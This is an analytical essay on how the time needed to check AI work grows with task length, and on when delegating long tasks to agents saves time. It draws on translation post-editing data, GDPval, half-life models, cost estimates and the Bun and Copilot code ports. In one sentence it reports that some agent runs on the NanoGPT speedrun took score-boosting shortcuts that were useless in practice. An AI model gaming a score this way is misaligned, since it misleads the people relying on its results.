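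At TranslateMedia, revising a colleague's translation took 20 to 30 percent as long as producing one. If we take Zouhar and colleagues' 53 percent as the high estimate, the checking ratio for a good translation is roughly between 0.2 and 0.5. Even if machines translated perfectly, a company that had someone check every sentence would work at most two to five times as fast as one that translated from scratch.

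Revisers might also speed up by checking less carefully. They worked 38 percent faster on post-edited texts than on human translations, although the company wanted the same quality for both. Terribile suggests that they may have taken post-editing less seriously or that the post-edited texts may have been better to begin with, but the records don't show which.

A single check also leaves errors behind. Translated reports about 50 errors per thousand words in raw machine translation, 10 after one professional reviews it and 5 after a second does. The first reviewer removes 80 percent of the errors, but the second removes only half of the rest, probably because the remaining errors are harder to notice.

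### Longer sentences and longer documents

Plitt and Masselot fitted straight lines to the average time that translators spent on sentences of up to 35 words. For a sentence of *n* words, the times in seconds were

$$T_{\text{post-edit}} = 3.0 + 2.99\,n, \qquad T_{\text{translate}} = 12.2 + 4.64\,n$$

A 10-word sentence took 33 seconds to post-edit and 59 to translate from scratch, a ratio of 0.56. A 30-word sentence took 93 and 151 seconds, a ratio of 0.61. Post-editing time therefore grew slightly faster than translation time, with a growth exponent *b* of about 1.09. This is because translators spent a fixed time on each sentence in addition to the time that depended on its length. The fixed time was 12 seconds when they worked from scratch but only 3 when they post-edited, so machine translation saved proportionally more time on short sentences.

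In a document, a translator also has to keep terms, references and tone consistent across pages. The translation of "supplier" on page 90 of a contract, for example, should match the one on page 3. Suppose that reading takes one second per word and that one word in a hundred requires looking up an earlier passage. If each lookup takes 20 seconds, lookups add 0.2 seconds per word however long the document is, and the exponent stays at 1. If lookups instead slow from 20 seconds in a text of 1,000 words to 80 seconds in one of 100,000, the total rises from 1.2 to 1.8 seconds per word, which raises the exponent to only about 1.09.

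None of the experiments above had people check the same text both as separate sentences and as a whole document. Green and colleagues hid the rest of the document. *LangMark* (2025) cites such a comparison for language models, which corrected translations better when they had the whole document. This confirms that some errors depend on context, but it doesn't show how much time people need to find them.

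The timing data may also leave out some of the work that grows with length. Plitt and Masselot removed sentences that took more than five minutes, which were 1.6 percent of all sentences but 22 percent of the recorded time. TranslateMedia's software deletes any pause longer than two minutes. In *Where Machine Beats Memory in Translation Speed*, Phrase, which sells translation software, removed every segment that took more than 30 seconds, although the average is about 20 seconds. Many of these delays are coffee breaks, but translators may spend others rereading an earlier chapter or researching a term.

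Most of the jobs were also short. The average post-editing job at TranslateMedia was about 1,900 words, which would take two to six hours to translate from scratch at typical speeds. The data are therefore good evidence that checking time grows roughly in proportion to the amount of work for jobs that take a few hours, but weak evidence about jobs that take weeks.

### Pay and automatic quality estimates

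As post-editing spread, some companies began to set translators' pay by edit distance, the share of characters that the translator changed. This doesn't pay translators for checking text that needs no changes. A translator who carefully reads 1,000 words and finds nothing to change has an edit distance of zero, although the work takes about 17 minutes even at one second per word. Terribile found only a moderate correlation between speed and edits to the machine's output (a Kendall's tau of −0.37, where −1 would mean that more edits always went with slower work). The correlation weakened to −0.19 when the count included edits to translations reused from earlier jobs. Terribile concludes that edit distance is a poor basis for pay. The company Translated pays for machine-translated words as well as those that people translate themselves, and reports that this raised translators' pay by 25 percent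 on average.

Companies have also found ways to avoid checking everything. TranslateMedia locks any sentence that exactly matches one in its store of past translations, so post-editors can't change it. This is fairly safe because people have already translated and revised that sentence, though it may not suit its new context.

Machine output that nobody has seen before is harder to exempt from checking. Quality estimation programs predict how good a machine translation is without comparing it with a human one. According to Sarti and colleagues, companies widely use these estimates to sort translations, and *LangMark* cites a proposal to leave a translation unedited if its score is above a threshold. A more detailed form of quality estimation marks the individual words that are probably wrong.

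Sarti and colleagues tested this finer version on medical abstracts and social media posts translated from English into Italian and Dutch. Some translators worked without highlights. Others saw highlights that came from one of two automatic methods or from edits that earlier translators had agreed on. The researchers also planted 13 critical errors, such as reversed meanings and altered numbers.

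Even highlights based on human edits did not make translators consistently faster. Translators still had to read the unmarked text, and some said they ignored the highlights and checked every sentence. But translators with highlights corrected 16 to 20 percent more of the planted errors, although most of them believed the highlights had made no difference.

To save that time, translators would have to read only the marked text, and these highlights were not good enough for that. Sarti and colleagues compared the highlights with the edits of translators who had worked without highlights. The automatic highlights covered only 24 to 37 percent of the characters those translators changed, and highlights from human edits covered 40 to 55 percent. Some of the edits that the highlights missed were probably matters of taste. One automatic method marked all 13 planted errors, so it may be much better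 at finding serious mistakes than ordinary ones. A Leiden University project that began in 2025 is studying whether highlights and suggested corrections from large language models help translators more.

Translated's error rates suggest roughly how accurate the sorting would have to be. Suppose a company publishes half of its machine translation unread and has people review the other half. If the unread half contains 10 of the 50 errors per thousand words, those 10 remain, and reviewers miss 8 of the other 40, for a total of 18. Checking everything would leave 10. The company could use the time it saved to review the riskier half again, but that would only cut the 8 missed errors to 4, leaving 14 in total. To match a full check in the same number of hours, the program would have to put about 89 percent of the errors in the half that people read. Partial checking can still be worthwhile where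 readers tolerate more errors, as they might in product reviews but not in medical instructions.

### Limits of the analogy with long agent tasks

A translator has the complete source text, which determines most of what the translation should contain, but an agent's task may have no such reference. In the earlier example of an online shop's tax calculations, a reviewer would have to find out how to treat old refunds before judging whether the new code handled them correctly.

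Most translation errors also affect only the sentence they appear in, so a reviewer can correct a wrong verb and move on. In a long agent task, an early mistake can invalidate all the later work that depends on it. In Epoch AI's trial, for example, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit too low and reported a false finding as a result.

Post-editors can do the whole task themselves, whereas a manager may give an agent work because nobody on the team can do it. Even competent people disagree about what needs changing. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), translators made about eight edits per hundred words to machine-translated research abstracts, while experts in language technology made more than 18. The paper suggests that the translators were more used to post-editing guidelines. An agent's user often has no such guidelines.

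All three differences make long agent tasks harder to check than translations, but translation is harder to check in other ways. A translation is always about as long as its source, so a longer task gives the reviewer more to read, which is not true of debugging. Reviewers can also run tests on software, but they have to read each sentence of a translation to judge its meaning. The checking ratio of 0.2 to 0.5 is therefore a reasonable guide for work that somebody has to read in full, such as a long report, but is probably too high for work with a short result that a test can confirm.

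The growth exponent of about 1, which means that correction time grows roughly in proportion to text length, is harder to apply to other AI work. It depends on translators having the complete source text and on errors being local. For an agent's report whose conclusions depend on many earlier steps, an exponent of 1 is better treated as a lower estimate.

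## The longest task worth delegating

A translator can usually keep most of a machine translation, but an agent can fail a long task outright, which wastes the hours someone spent checking its output. Whether delegation saves time therefore depends on the success rate and the checking time at each task length.

Suppose a manager gives an agent a task that would take a person *t* hours, and someone checks the output. If it passes, the manager uses it. If it fails, a person does the whole task by hand. Assume for now that checking never misses a failure and that a failed attempt contains nothing worth keeping. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*(*t*), the expected human time is V(*t*) + (1 − *p*(*t*))·*t*. Doing the task by hand takes *t* hours, so delegation saves

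$$t - V(t) - \big(1-p(t)\big)\,t \;=\; p(t)\,t - a\,t^{\,b}$$

Delegation saves time on average as long as the success rate, *p*(*t*), is higher than the checking ratio, a·t^(b−1). The break-even length is the longest task for which that is true. On a 40-hour task with a 50 percent success rate and four hours of checking, the user saves 36 hours if the AI succeeds and loses four if it fails, for an average saving of 16 hours.

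*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations, used the same rule to estimate how much time AI could save. The 220 tasks it used take a professional 404 minutes on average, and experts took 109 minutes to review a model's work, a checking ratio of 0.27. An output counted as a success if an expert preferred it to a human professional's version. The speeds in the table are relative to a professional working without AI.

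| Model | Success rate | Speed with one attempt | Speed when retrying until one passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-4o's success rate is below the break-even rate of 0.27, so using it would slow a professional down, while o4-mini's is just above it and saves almost no time. The review time is only a rough measure of checking time, because the experts were comparing at least two versions of the work. Requiring experts to prefer the model's version is also a strict standard for success. When other experts rated the GPT-5 outputs that had lost, only about 29 percent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If a firm had also used the rest of these outputs, GPT-5's success rate would have been about 82 percent and the speedup about 2.2×.

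### Break-even lengths for different growth exponents

Ord's half-life formula, in which *p* is 2^(−t/h) for a model with a 50 percent horizon of *h*, makes the algebra simple. If *b* is 1, the checking ratio is *a* at every length, and the break-even length is

$$t^{*} = h\,\log_2(1/a)$$

The break-even length equals the 50 percent horizon only if checking takes half as long as doing the work. At GDPval's ratio of checking time to working time, 0.27, the break-even length is 1.9 times the horizon, and at a ratio of 0.1 it is 3.3 times. Doubling the horizon doubles the break-even length.

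For other values of *b* the equation has to be solved numerically. The table assumes, as before, that a one-hour task takes six minutes to check.

| 50 percent horizon | b = 0.8 | b = 1 | b = 1.25 | b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 194 hours | 133 hours | 71 hours | 32 hours |
| 160 hours | 842 hours | 532 hours | 220 hours | 60 hours |
| 640 hours | 3,640 hours | 2,126 hours | 636 hours | 83 hours |

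When *b* is 1.5, a horizon 16 times as long raises the break-even length only from 32 to 83 hours. No horizon can raise it above 100 hours, because checking a 100-hour task takes 100 hours, so even a model that never failed would save no time. When *b* is 0.8, the break-even length grows slightly faster than the horizon.

Evidence from code review suggested that checking effort grows with lines of code raised to an exponent a little above 1, though nobody has measured this exponent for long agent tasks. If it is 1.25, the break-even length still grows ninefold when the horizon grows sixteenfold. A month-long task would then be worth delegating to a model with a 160-hour horizon, but not to one with a 40-hour horizon.

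### The length that saves the most

A manager has no reason to aim for the break-even length, where the average saving is zero. With a 40-hour horizon, a checking ratio of 0.1 and *b* equal to 1, that length is 133 hours, and the agent succeeds on only one in ten such tasks. For each of the other nine, someone spends 13 hours checking and then more than three weeks doing the work.

With the same numbers, delegating a 45-hour task saves the most time, about 16 hours on average. For any constant checking ratio up to a quarter, the length that saves the most time is between 0.8 and 1.4 times the 50 percent horizon. The horizon is therefore a better guide to that length than to the longest task worth delegating.

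If reviewers are scarce, a firm should instead look at the time saved per hour of checking, which is the success rate divided by the checking ratio, minus one. When *b* is 1 or more, the shortest tasks save the most time per hour of checking. At a constant checking ratio of 0.1, an hour of checking saves almost nine hours on very short tasks, four hours on tasks at the 50 percent time horizon, and none on tasks at the break-even length.

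Very short tasks are less worth delegating when the reviewer has to learn what each one is for. If that takes half an hour, and checking takes another tenth of the task's length, the best task length for a model with a 40-hour horizon is about 15 hours. At that length, each hour of checking saves nearly five hours. The break-even length hardly changes, at 131 hours, almost nine times the best length.

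With *b* at 1.5, even a model that never failed would save at most 15 hours on any one task. The saving would be largest on a 44-hour task, which would take 30 hours to check. The model could save more only if its users knew it was reliable enough for them to check its work less.

### Usable failures

A failed attempt often contains something useful. If it reduces the time needed to redo the task by a share *s*, delegation pays while

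$$p + (1-p)\,s > a\,t^{\,b-1}$$

When *b* is 1 and *s* is greater than *a*, delegating saves time at every task length, because even an attempt certain to fail saves more time than it takes to check. METR's repair estimates for agent code that failed its tests put *s* at about 0.4 for short programming tasks. For long tasks, *s* may be much lower, because an early mistake can ruin all the later work that depends on it.

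Usable failures help less if *b* is 1.5. Setting *s* to 0.3 raises the break-even length for a 40-hour horizon from 32 hours to 41 but leaves the 100-hour limit unchanged.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) recalculated the GDPval speedup for GPT-5 under different assumptions about how much extra time a failure takes. The speedup is 3.56× if failures add no time and 1.12× if each one requires a complete redo. The upper figure doesn't depend on the quality of the model's work, because an expert who spends 109 minutes reviewing every 404-minute task can't work much more than 3.6 times as fast.

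### Retries

If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, getting one good output takes V/*p* hours of checking on average. This average is less than *t* exactly when *p* exceeds the checking ratio. Retrying therefore leaves the break-even length unchanged, but increases the saving on shorter tasks and the loss on longer ones. In the 40-hour example, retrying raises the average saving from 16 hours to 32. In the GDPval estimates, it makes GPT-5 more worthwhile and GPT-4o less so.

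Patwardhan and colleagues point out that this underrates the models, since a user can improve the instructions after a failure and gets faster at reviewing the same task. But it also overrates them, because attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. If GPT-5 always succeeds on a third of tasks near its horizon, always fails on another third, and succeeds half the time on the rest, its chance of success is 50 percent on the first attempt, 17 percent on the second if the first fails, and 10 percent on the third if the first two fail.

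A user with a checking ratio of 0.1 should therefore stop after two attempts, because a third would only break even. At GDPval's ratio of 0.27, even a second attempt isn't worth checking unless the user can explain to the model what went wrong.

### Missed errors

Reviewers also miss failures. Suppose they miss a share *m*, and each missed failure later costs *D* hours. Missing one avoids the *t* hours of redoing the task at the time, so delegation saves

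$$p\,t - V(t) - (1-p)\,m\,(D - t)$$

If checking always takes a tenth as long as doing the task by hand, and reviewers catch every failure, the longest task worth delegating to an AI with a 50 percent time horizon of 40 hours is 133 hours. If reviewers miss one failure in ten, and each missed failure wastes three times as many hours as the task takes, the limit falls to 80 hours.

The damage may also grow faster than the task, because a fault in a month of work can affect more of a business than a fault in an afternoon's work. Suppose *D* grows with the square of task length, so that a missed failure does 20 hours of damage on a 20-hour task and 180 hours on a 60-hour task. Horizons of 40, 160 and 640 hours then give break-even lengths of 72, 168 and 368 hours. The break-even length now grows more slowly than the horizon, even though checking time grows only in proportion to task length.

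Lijo calculates how long an error must take to fix before it cancels out a time saving. The example comes from an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task they had chosen because GPT-4 did it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes, and 84.5 percent of them got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, but only 60 percent got it right. The time saved disappears if a wrong answer takes more than about 47 minutes to fix.

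#### Who bears the damage

The person who delegates a task may not be the one harmed by mistakes in it. In the example where reviewers miss one failure in ten, a worker who bears none of the later damage saves time by delegating tasks of any length, but their employer is worse off when a task is longer than 80 hours.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict with a worker who chooses both whether to delegate and how carefully to check. In the model, a small difference in the ability to spot errors can abruptly change whether a worker delegates the task or checks the AI's output. Some workers delegate more than is good for their employer even though they know exactly how reliable the AI is, so a firm can't assume that its staff will stop delegating at the task length that is best for the firm.

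#### How much checking is worthwhile

So far, checking time has depended only on the length of the task. A sensible reviewer would also spend less time on the work of a model that rarely fails. Lijo borrows a formula from the theory of searching for hidden objects. If a fault takes *f* hours to find on average, and an output is faulty with probability *q*, the best checking time is

$$V = f\,\ln\!\left(\frac{q}{q_0}\right), \qquad q_0 = \frac{f}{D-t}$$

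Here *D* − *t* is how much more is lost by missing a fault than by catching it and redoing the task. When the error rate is below *q*₀, checking is not worth the effort.

Suppose finding a fault takes 3 percent of the task's length on average, and a missed fault wastes more time than a caught one, by twice the task's length. A model with a 40-hour horizon fails on 7 percent of four-hour tasks and 50 percent of 40-hour tasks. The best checking time rises from 11 minutes for the four-hour task to 4.2 hours for the 40-hour task. It grows 23-fold when the task is ten times as long, which is a growth exponent of almost 1.4. The time needed to find a fault grows only in proportion to length, so the extra growth comes from the higher failure rate on longer tasks.

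In the same formula, the best checking time falls as models improve. With a 640-hour horizon, it is an hour and a quarter for a 40-hour task. The 100-hour limit for *b* = 1.5 is therefore too strict if users can safely check less as models improve.

But users need evidence that the model has improved. In this example, checking stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls to 1.5 percent. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is that low, a user would have to check about 200 similar outputs and find no faults. Few firms will ever give an agent 200 similar month-long tasks.

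Trusting a model too much wastes more time than trusting it too little. Lijo calculates that if a fault takes five minutes to find, a user who underestimates the error rate by a factor of ten appears to save 12 minutes per task but loses 33 once the missed faults are counted. Overestimating the rate by the same factor wastes only about seven minutes.

Lijo tested how a stated error rate affects an AI model's checking of financial briefs, 30 percent of which contained a wrong figure. The model missed no errors when its instructions gave the true rate. When they put the rate at 3 percent, it looked up seven fewer of the nine figures on average and missed errors in 22.5 percent of briefs. People may react less mechanically, but a manager who applies METR's success rates to their own firm's work could make a similar mistake.

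### A falling hazard

The break-even lengths above assume a constant hazard, but Hamilton (2026) found that the hazard falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) puts the exponent κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. With a 40-hour horizon and a constant checking ratio of 0.1, these values raise the break-even length from 133 hours to between 152 (κ = 0.9) and 296 (κ = 0.6).

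If *b* is 1.5, a falling hazard shortens the break-even length. With κ at 0.6, the break-even length drops from 32 hours to 31 for a 40-hour horizon, and from 83 to 69 for a 640-hour horizon. It is then shorter than the 50 percent horizon, and on tasks that short a falling hazard implies more failures than a constant one. A falling hazard also implies better odds on very long tasks, but this doesn't help because those tasks take too long to check.

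The apparent fall may only reflect a mixture of easy and hard tasks, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* also argues. A manager who delegates every task of a given length needs only the overall success rate, but one who can recognise the hard tasks can set a separate limit for them. In the earlier example, half of all tasks had a half-life of 10 hours and half had one of 160. With a constant checking ratio of 0.1, the break-even length is 372 hours for all tasks together, 33 hours for the hard ones and 532 hours for the easy ones. A manager who used the combined figure would lose time on hard tasks between 33 and 372 hours long.

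### Published models of agent costs

In *Agent Economics*, Stakenborg (2026) combined Ord's half-life with the price of computing to estimate when an agent is cheaper than a person. The agent has a 50 percent horizon of five hours, takes 80 steps for each hour of human work at $0.22 a step, and retries until it succeeds. The person costs $150 an hour. An eight-hour task costs $597 with the agent and $1,200 with the person, but a 16-hour task costs $3,286 with the agent and $2,400 with the person. For a 40-hour task, the agent needs 256 attempts and costs about $243,000, compared with $6,000 for the person.

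Most of that steep increase comes from assuming that the agent keeps retrying. If a person took over after one failed attempt, the 40-hour task would cost about $7,000, or 17 percent more than without the agent. The estimate is still a useful warning against retrying tasks far beyond a model's horizon.

The checking costs in *Agent Economics* have little support. Stakenborg sets oversight at 15 percent of the human hourly rate for at most four hours, and gives no source for either number. The cost of oversight therefore stops growing once a task exceeds four hours (a growth exponent of zero). Even on a two-week task, it never exceeds $90, the price of 36 minutes of a person's time. The totals for one-, two- and eight-hour tasks also include oversight only once, however many attempts the agent makes.

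Stakenborg revised the model a day later, after a comment from Ord. The revised version has a falling hazard, with κ at 0.7, and assumes that reviewing each attempt takes 20 percent of the task's length. Under these assumptions, a model with a 40-hour horizon needs two attempts on average to complete a week-long task, which cost $1,408 in computing and $2,400 in review. Stakenborg concludes that human verification, not computing, is the dominant cost of complex tasks.

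That conclusion follows from the inputs. Reviewing for 20 percent of the task's length costs $30 per hour of task length, while the agent's steps cost $17.60. If the review share were below about 12 percent, computing would cost more than review. Stakenborg calls the 20 percent a rough estimate. In *The Half-Life Tax*, the calculator that accompanies the model, the user sets the review share, which starts at zero.

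For tasks of a few hours, it is reasonable to guess that checking takes 20 percent as long as the task. That is a little below GDPval's 27 percent and at the bottom of the range for translation. The assumption that this share stays constant as tasks lengthen is harder to defend, and the results for long tasks depend on it. Under the revised model, if computing were free, a 160-hour task would be worth delegating once the horizon passed 48 hours. If checking instead took six minutes for a one-hour task and grew with task length to the power of 1.5, checking the 160-hour task would take 202 hours, and delegating it would not be worthwhile at any horizon.

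### The dispute over computing costs

Delegation also requires paying for computing. If this costs a share *c* of what a person would charge for the task, delegation saves money only if *p* is greater than the checking ratio plus *c*. If *c* rises as horizons lengthen, agents could become too expensive for long tasks even when their work is easy to check.

Ord raised this possibility in December 2025, using a METR chart that shows how models' horizons grow with spending on computing. He divided the amount spent on each model by the horizon it reached, then compared that hourly cost with a human rate of about $120. At their cheapest, models cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour, but they cost far more near their longest horizons. GPT-5's cost rose from about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3's reached $350. Ord considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs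 were rising exponentially, but warned that the chart covered few models and that METR had estimated the prices for OpenAI's models.

A 2026 reply used METR's records of individual runs and reached the opposite conclusion. On tasks near a model's 50 percent horizon, successful runs by the leading models cost about 3 percent of what a person would cost, and that share had not risen as horizons grew. Capping spending at 1/32 of the human cost barely slowed the growth of horizons, which still doubled about every three months.

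According to the reply, Ord's method also inflates the hourly cost. To reach a given 50 percent horizon, a model must succeed on some tasks much longer than the horizon, so its budget has to cover those expensive tasks, but Ord divided that budget by the shorter horizon. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, while Ord's method requires a budget of more than $10.

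The reply is more convincing on this point because it uses the cost of actual runs. But its 3 percent figure is probably too low for a typical task, because it counts only successes, and models may succeed mostly on tasks that are cheap for their length. Including failures raised the cost of some reasoning models. The figure may also not apply to how people use agents at work. The median OpenAI researcher's $2,400 of agent use a day, at list prices, would pay for 16 hours of human work at $150 an hour.

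On open-ended problems, an agent can always spend more in search of a better result. METR (2026) measures agents on such problems by their "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people achieve more than an agent for the same money. Its example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimates that each 1 percent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

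The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports expenditure horizons from $0 to $3,300, depending on the model. The upper figure would buy 22 hours of human work, while people had put about $250,000 worth of effort into the contest. METR tested no model newer than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so current models may do much better. A program scores the contest, but the results still needed careful checking. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise, and several runs included shortcuts that improved the score but would have been useless in practice.

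If the 3 percent figure is even roughly right, checking time matters more than computing cost for self-contained tasks near a model's horizon. With a 40-hour horizon and a constant checking ratio of 0.1, adding computing at 3 percent of human cost shortens the break-even length from 133 hours to 118. Doubling the checking ratio to 0.2 would shorten it further, to 85 hours. If *b* is 1.5, making computing free would lengthen the break-even length by less than two hours.

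Cheaper computing also makes it more tempting to skip the check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling quickly, while the cost of verifying it rises as agents take on longer tasks, because feedback comes later and few people have the expertise to judge the results. It predicts that firms will use more unverified work, and so accumulate hidden risks, rather than slow down to a pace reviewers can match.

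## Ways to keep checking from growing with the work

Some ways to reduce checking time lower *a*, the time it takes to check a one-hour task, and others lower the growth exponent *b*. For long tasks, the exponent matters more. If *a* is six minutes and *b* is 1.5, checking a month-long task takes 216 hours. Halving *a* cuts that to 108 hours, while lowering *b* to 1 cuts it to 17.

### Formal proof

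Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language that lets a program called a proof checker confirm that every step follows from earlier ones. A person then has to check only that the formal statement is the one they wanted to prove. This takes the same time whether the proof is one page or a million lines long, so the growth exponent is close to zero.

The review of Thomas Hales's proof of Kepler's conjecture shows how much work this can save reviewers. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more space than the way greengrocers stack oranges, which fills about 74 percent. Hales announced his proof in 1998, with about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of programs and data. Twelve referees reviewed it for the *Annals of Mathematics*, and after four years they were 99 percent certain the proof was right but could not check all the computer calculations. The journal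 published it in 2005.

Hales had meanwhile begun writing a formal version, which a large team finished in 2014. That took eleven years, far longer than the refereeing, so the formal proof saved no work overall. But anyone can now rerun the check on a computer. They still have to trust the proof checker, though the core of the main checker Hales used is only a few hundred lines long, so people can inspect it thoroughly.

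Mathematicians can check AI proofs in the same way. In December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. The paper constructs an operator with no such subspace. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, from Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

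The statement is one sentence long, but it is easy to get wrong. Without the word "infinite-dimensional", the problem has a trivial answer, because a one-dimensional space has no subspaces except zero and itself, so any operator on it is a counterexample. A proof checker would accept a two-line proof of that version, because it tests only whether the proof establishes the statement. Someone who knows the subject has to check that the statement is the right one, and read the formal definitions behind words such as "bounded" and "closed".

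For software, the statement to be proved can be as long as the work. To prove that the online shop's new tax code is correct, someone would first have to specify the right amount for every order and refund. Writing and checking that specification might take as long as checking the code. Formal proof therefore keeps the exponent near zero only when the requirements stay short as the work gets longer, which is common in mathematics but rare elsewhere.

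### An existing version to compare with

When programmers port software to another programming language, the new version should do what the old one did. The old program and its tests supply the correct answers, and a computer can make most of the comparisons. Human checking time grows mainly with the number of differences someone has to investigate, which can be small even for a very large program.

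#### Bun

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to port it from the language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the old version had 535,496 lines and that the port took 11 days, with one engineer supervising up to 64 copies of Claude at a time. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and has owned Bun since December 2025, so he is an interested party.

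Before the main run, Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns in the code, then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that Claude wrote the whole translation in about two days, after which the Rust compiler found about 1,600 errors. Claude fixed those in about 12 hours. The compiler checks code without taking any human time, and it rejects many of the memory faults that had caused problems in the old version.

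Bun's own tests did most of the remaining checking. They were written in TypeScript, a third language, so they ran on both versions, and they made more than a million comparisons on each operating system. At first 972 test files failed. Two days later only 23 did, and Sumner merged the port once every test passed on every platform.

Other copies of Claude also reviewed the code, with two looking for faults in each change. These two saw the change but not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it. In one case, they found code that compiled without errors but would have freed the same memory twice. Sumner checked that the reviews were catching real discrepancies, read a lot of the code alongside the original, and made sure the tests were running.

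This was far less human effort than a full review. The port added about a million lines, which would take one person 6,700 hours to inspect at the pace of Fagan's meetings. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year to do the port by hand, or about 6,000 hours in total. The eleven days up to the merge contain 264 hours, so even if Sumner had spent all of them checking, the checking ratio would have been below 0.05. That ratio leaves out the later repairs and the years Bun's developers had spent writing the tests.

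Users and developers later found 19 regressions, things that had worked in the old version and no longer did. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a line that updated a list sat inside a debugging check. Zig runs that line in every build, but Rust removes it from the version that users get, so a feature worked in testing and failed after release. Another regression came from a temporary value that Claude had left in place. It cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. Somebody comparing the two versions could easily miss the first fault, and no test used enough files to expose the second.

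Nineteen faults is a small number for a program of this size, but the count includes only those that people have found. Since the merge, the team has completed 11 rounds of automated security review. It also runs fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it fails. After 100 billion runs, fuzzing had led to about 15 proposed fixes, which people review.

The old version is also an imperfect guide to what the new one should do, because a port that copied its behaviour perfectly would keep its bugs. According to Sumner, the first Rust release fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig release, which the old tests had evidently missed.

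Someone also has to check that the tests stay the same. On Hacker News, a user named Jarred, apparently Jarred Sumner, wrote that the merge changed 28 test files, adding 1,312 lines and removing 141. Most of the additions were new tests, and some existing tests became more demanding because the Rust version could handle more deeply nested files before running out of memory. A sceptical reviewer could read the 141 deleted lines in an hour, which is probably a better use of the time than reading 150 of the million new lines.

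#### GitHub's Copilot agent

GitHub took a slower route when it ported the software that runs its Copilot coding agent from TypeScript to Rust. It divided the work into 128 pull requests, used automated tests and human review, and connected the old and new code so it could keep releasing the product throughout. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the rewrite produced more than 800,000 lines in about 14.5 weeks. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says it would have cost too much before agents.

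The pull requests averaged about 6,250 lines, more than 15 times the maximum that SmartBear recommends reviewing at once. At SmartBear's top speed of 500 lines an hour, reading all of the new code would take 1,600 hours, but 14.5 working weeks contain only 580. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that headlines credited the migration to one engineer and $120,000 of computing. One engineer could not have read all the code at that speed in that time, so either several people reviewed it or much of the assurance came from the tests.

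Porting in stages makes faults easier to locate, even if nobody reads the code, because a fault that appears just after a release is probably in the part that just changed. Danjou, a developer who ported a small tool from Python to Rust one command at a time, argues that nobody can review a million lines in a single merge, and calls such a merge "merging hope". Bun's record suggests that this is too harsh when the tests are as thorough as Bun's, but it seems right for a program with few tests.

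We can learn little from either port about how much effort it takes to check new work. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists both among five recent rewrites by large software companies. AI suits such projects partly because the old product already shows what the new one should do. If Sumner had asked for 6,000 hours' worth of new features instead, people would have had to decide what each one should do and write tests for it.

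### Splitting the work at checkpoints

A manager can divide a long task into parts and have someone check each part before the next one starts. For this to work, the parts need agreed interfaces, which specify what each part receives and what it must return. If every part takes *c* hours of human work, a task of length *t* has *t*/*c* parts, and the total checking time is

$$V(t) = \frac{t}{c}\cdot a\,c^{\,b} = \big(a\,c^{\,b-1}\big)\,t$$

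When a task is split into parts of a fixed size, the time to check the parts grows only in proportion to the task's length, whatever the exponent *b*. With *a* at 0.1 and *b* at 1.5, a 160-hour task takes 202 hours to check as a whole. Checking it as eight 20-hour parts takes 72 hours, plus the time to check that the parts fit together.

Checkpoints also catch errors before other work depends on them. Suppose an agent misreads a requirement in the second of eight 20-hour parts, and checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work. If the reviewer notices at the next checkpoint, the agent redoes one part and the reviewer spends two hours rechecking it. If nobody checks until the end, the agent has to redo seven parts, which take 14 hours to recheck.

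The difference is larger still when the agent would probably fail the task as a whole. Under Ord's half-life formula, an agent with a 40-hour horizon completes a 160-hour task 6 percent of the time, but a 20-hour part 71 percent of the time. If a person checks each part and redoes the ones that fail, the eight parts take about 63 hours of human time. If designing the interfaces and testing the finished whole take another 16 hours, the total is 79 hours, about half the time needed to do everything by hand. Delegating the task in one piece takes 166 hours of human time on average, slightly more than doing it without the agent.

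This example assumes someone can divide the task sensibly in advance, which is difficult for most of METR's long tasks. Designing the interfaces may also be the hardest part of the job. If an interface leaves out a rule that two parts need to share, both parts can pass their checks and still fail to work together.

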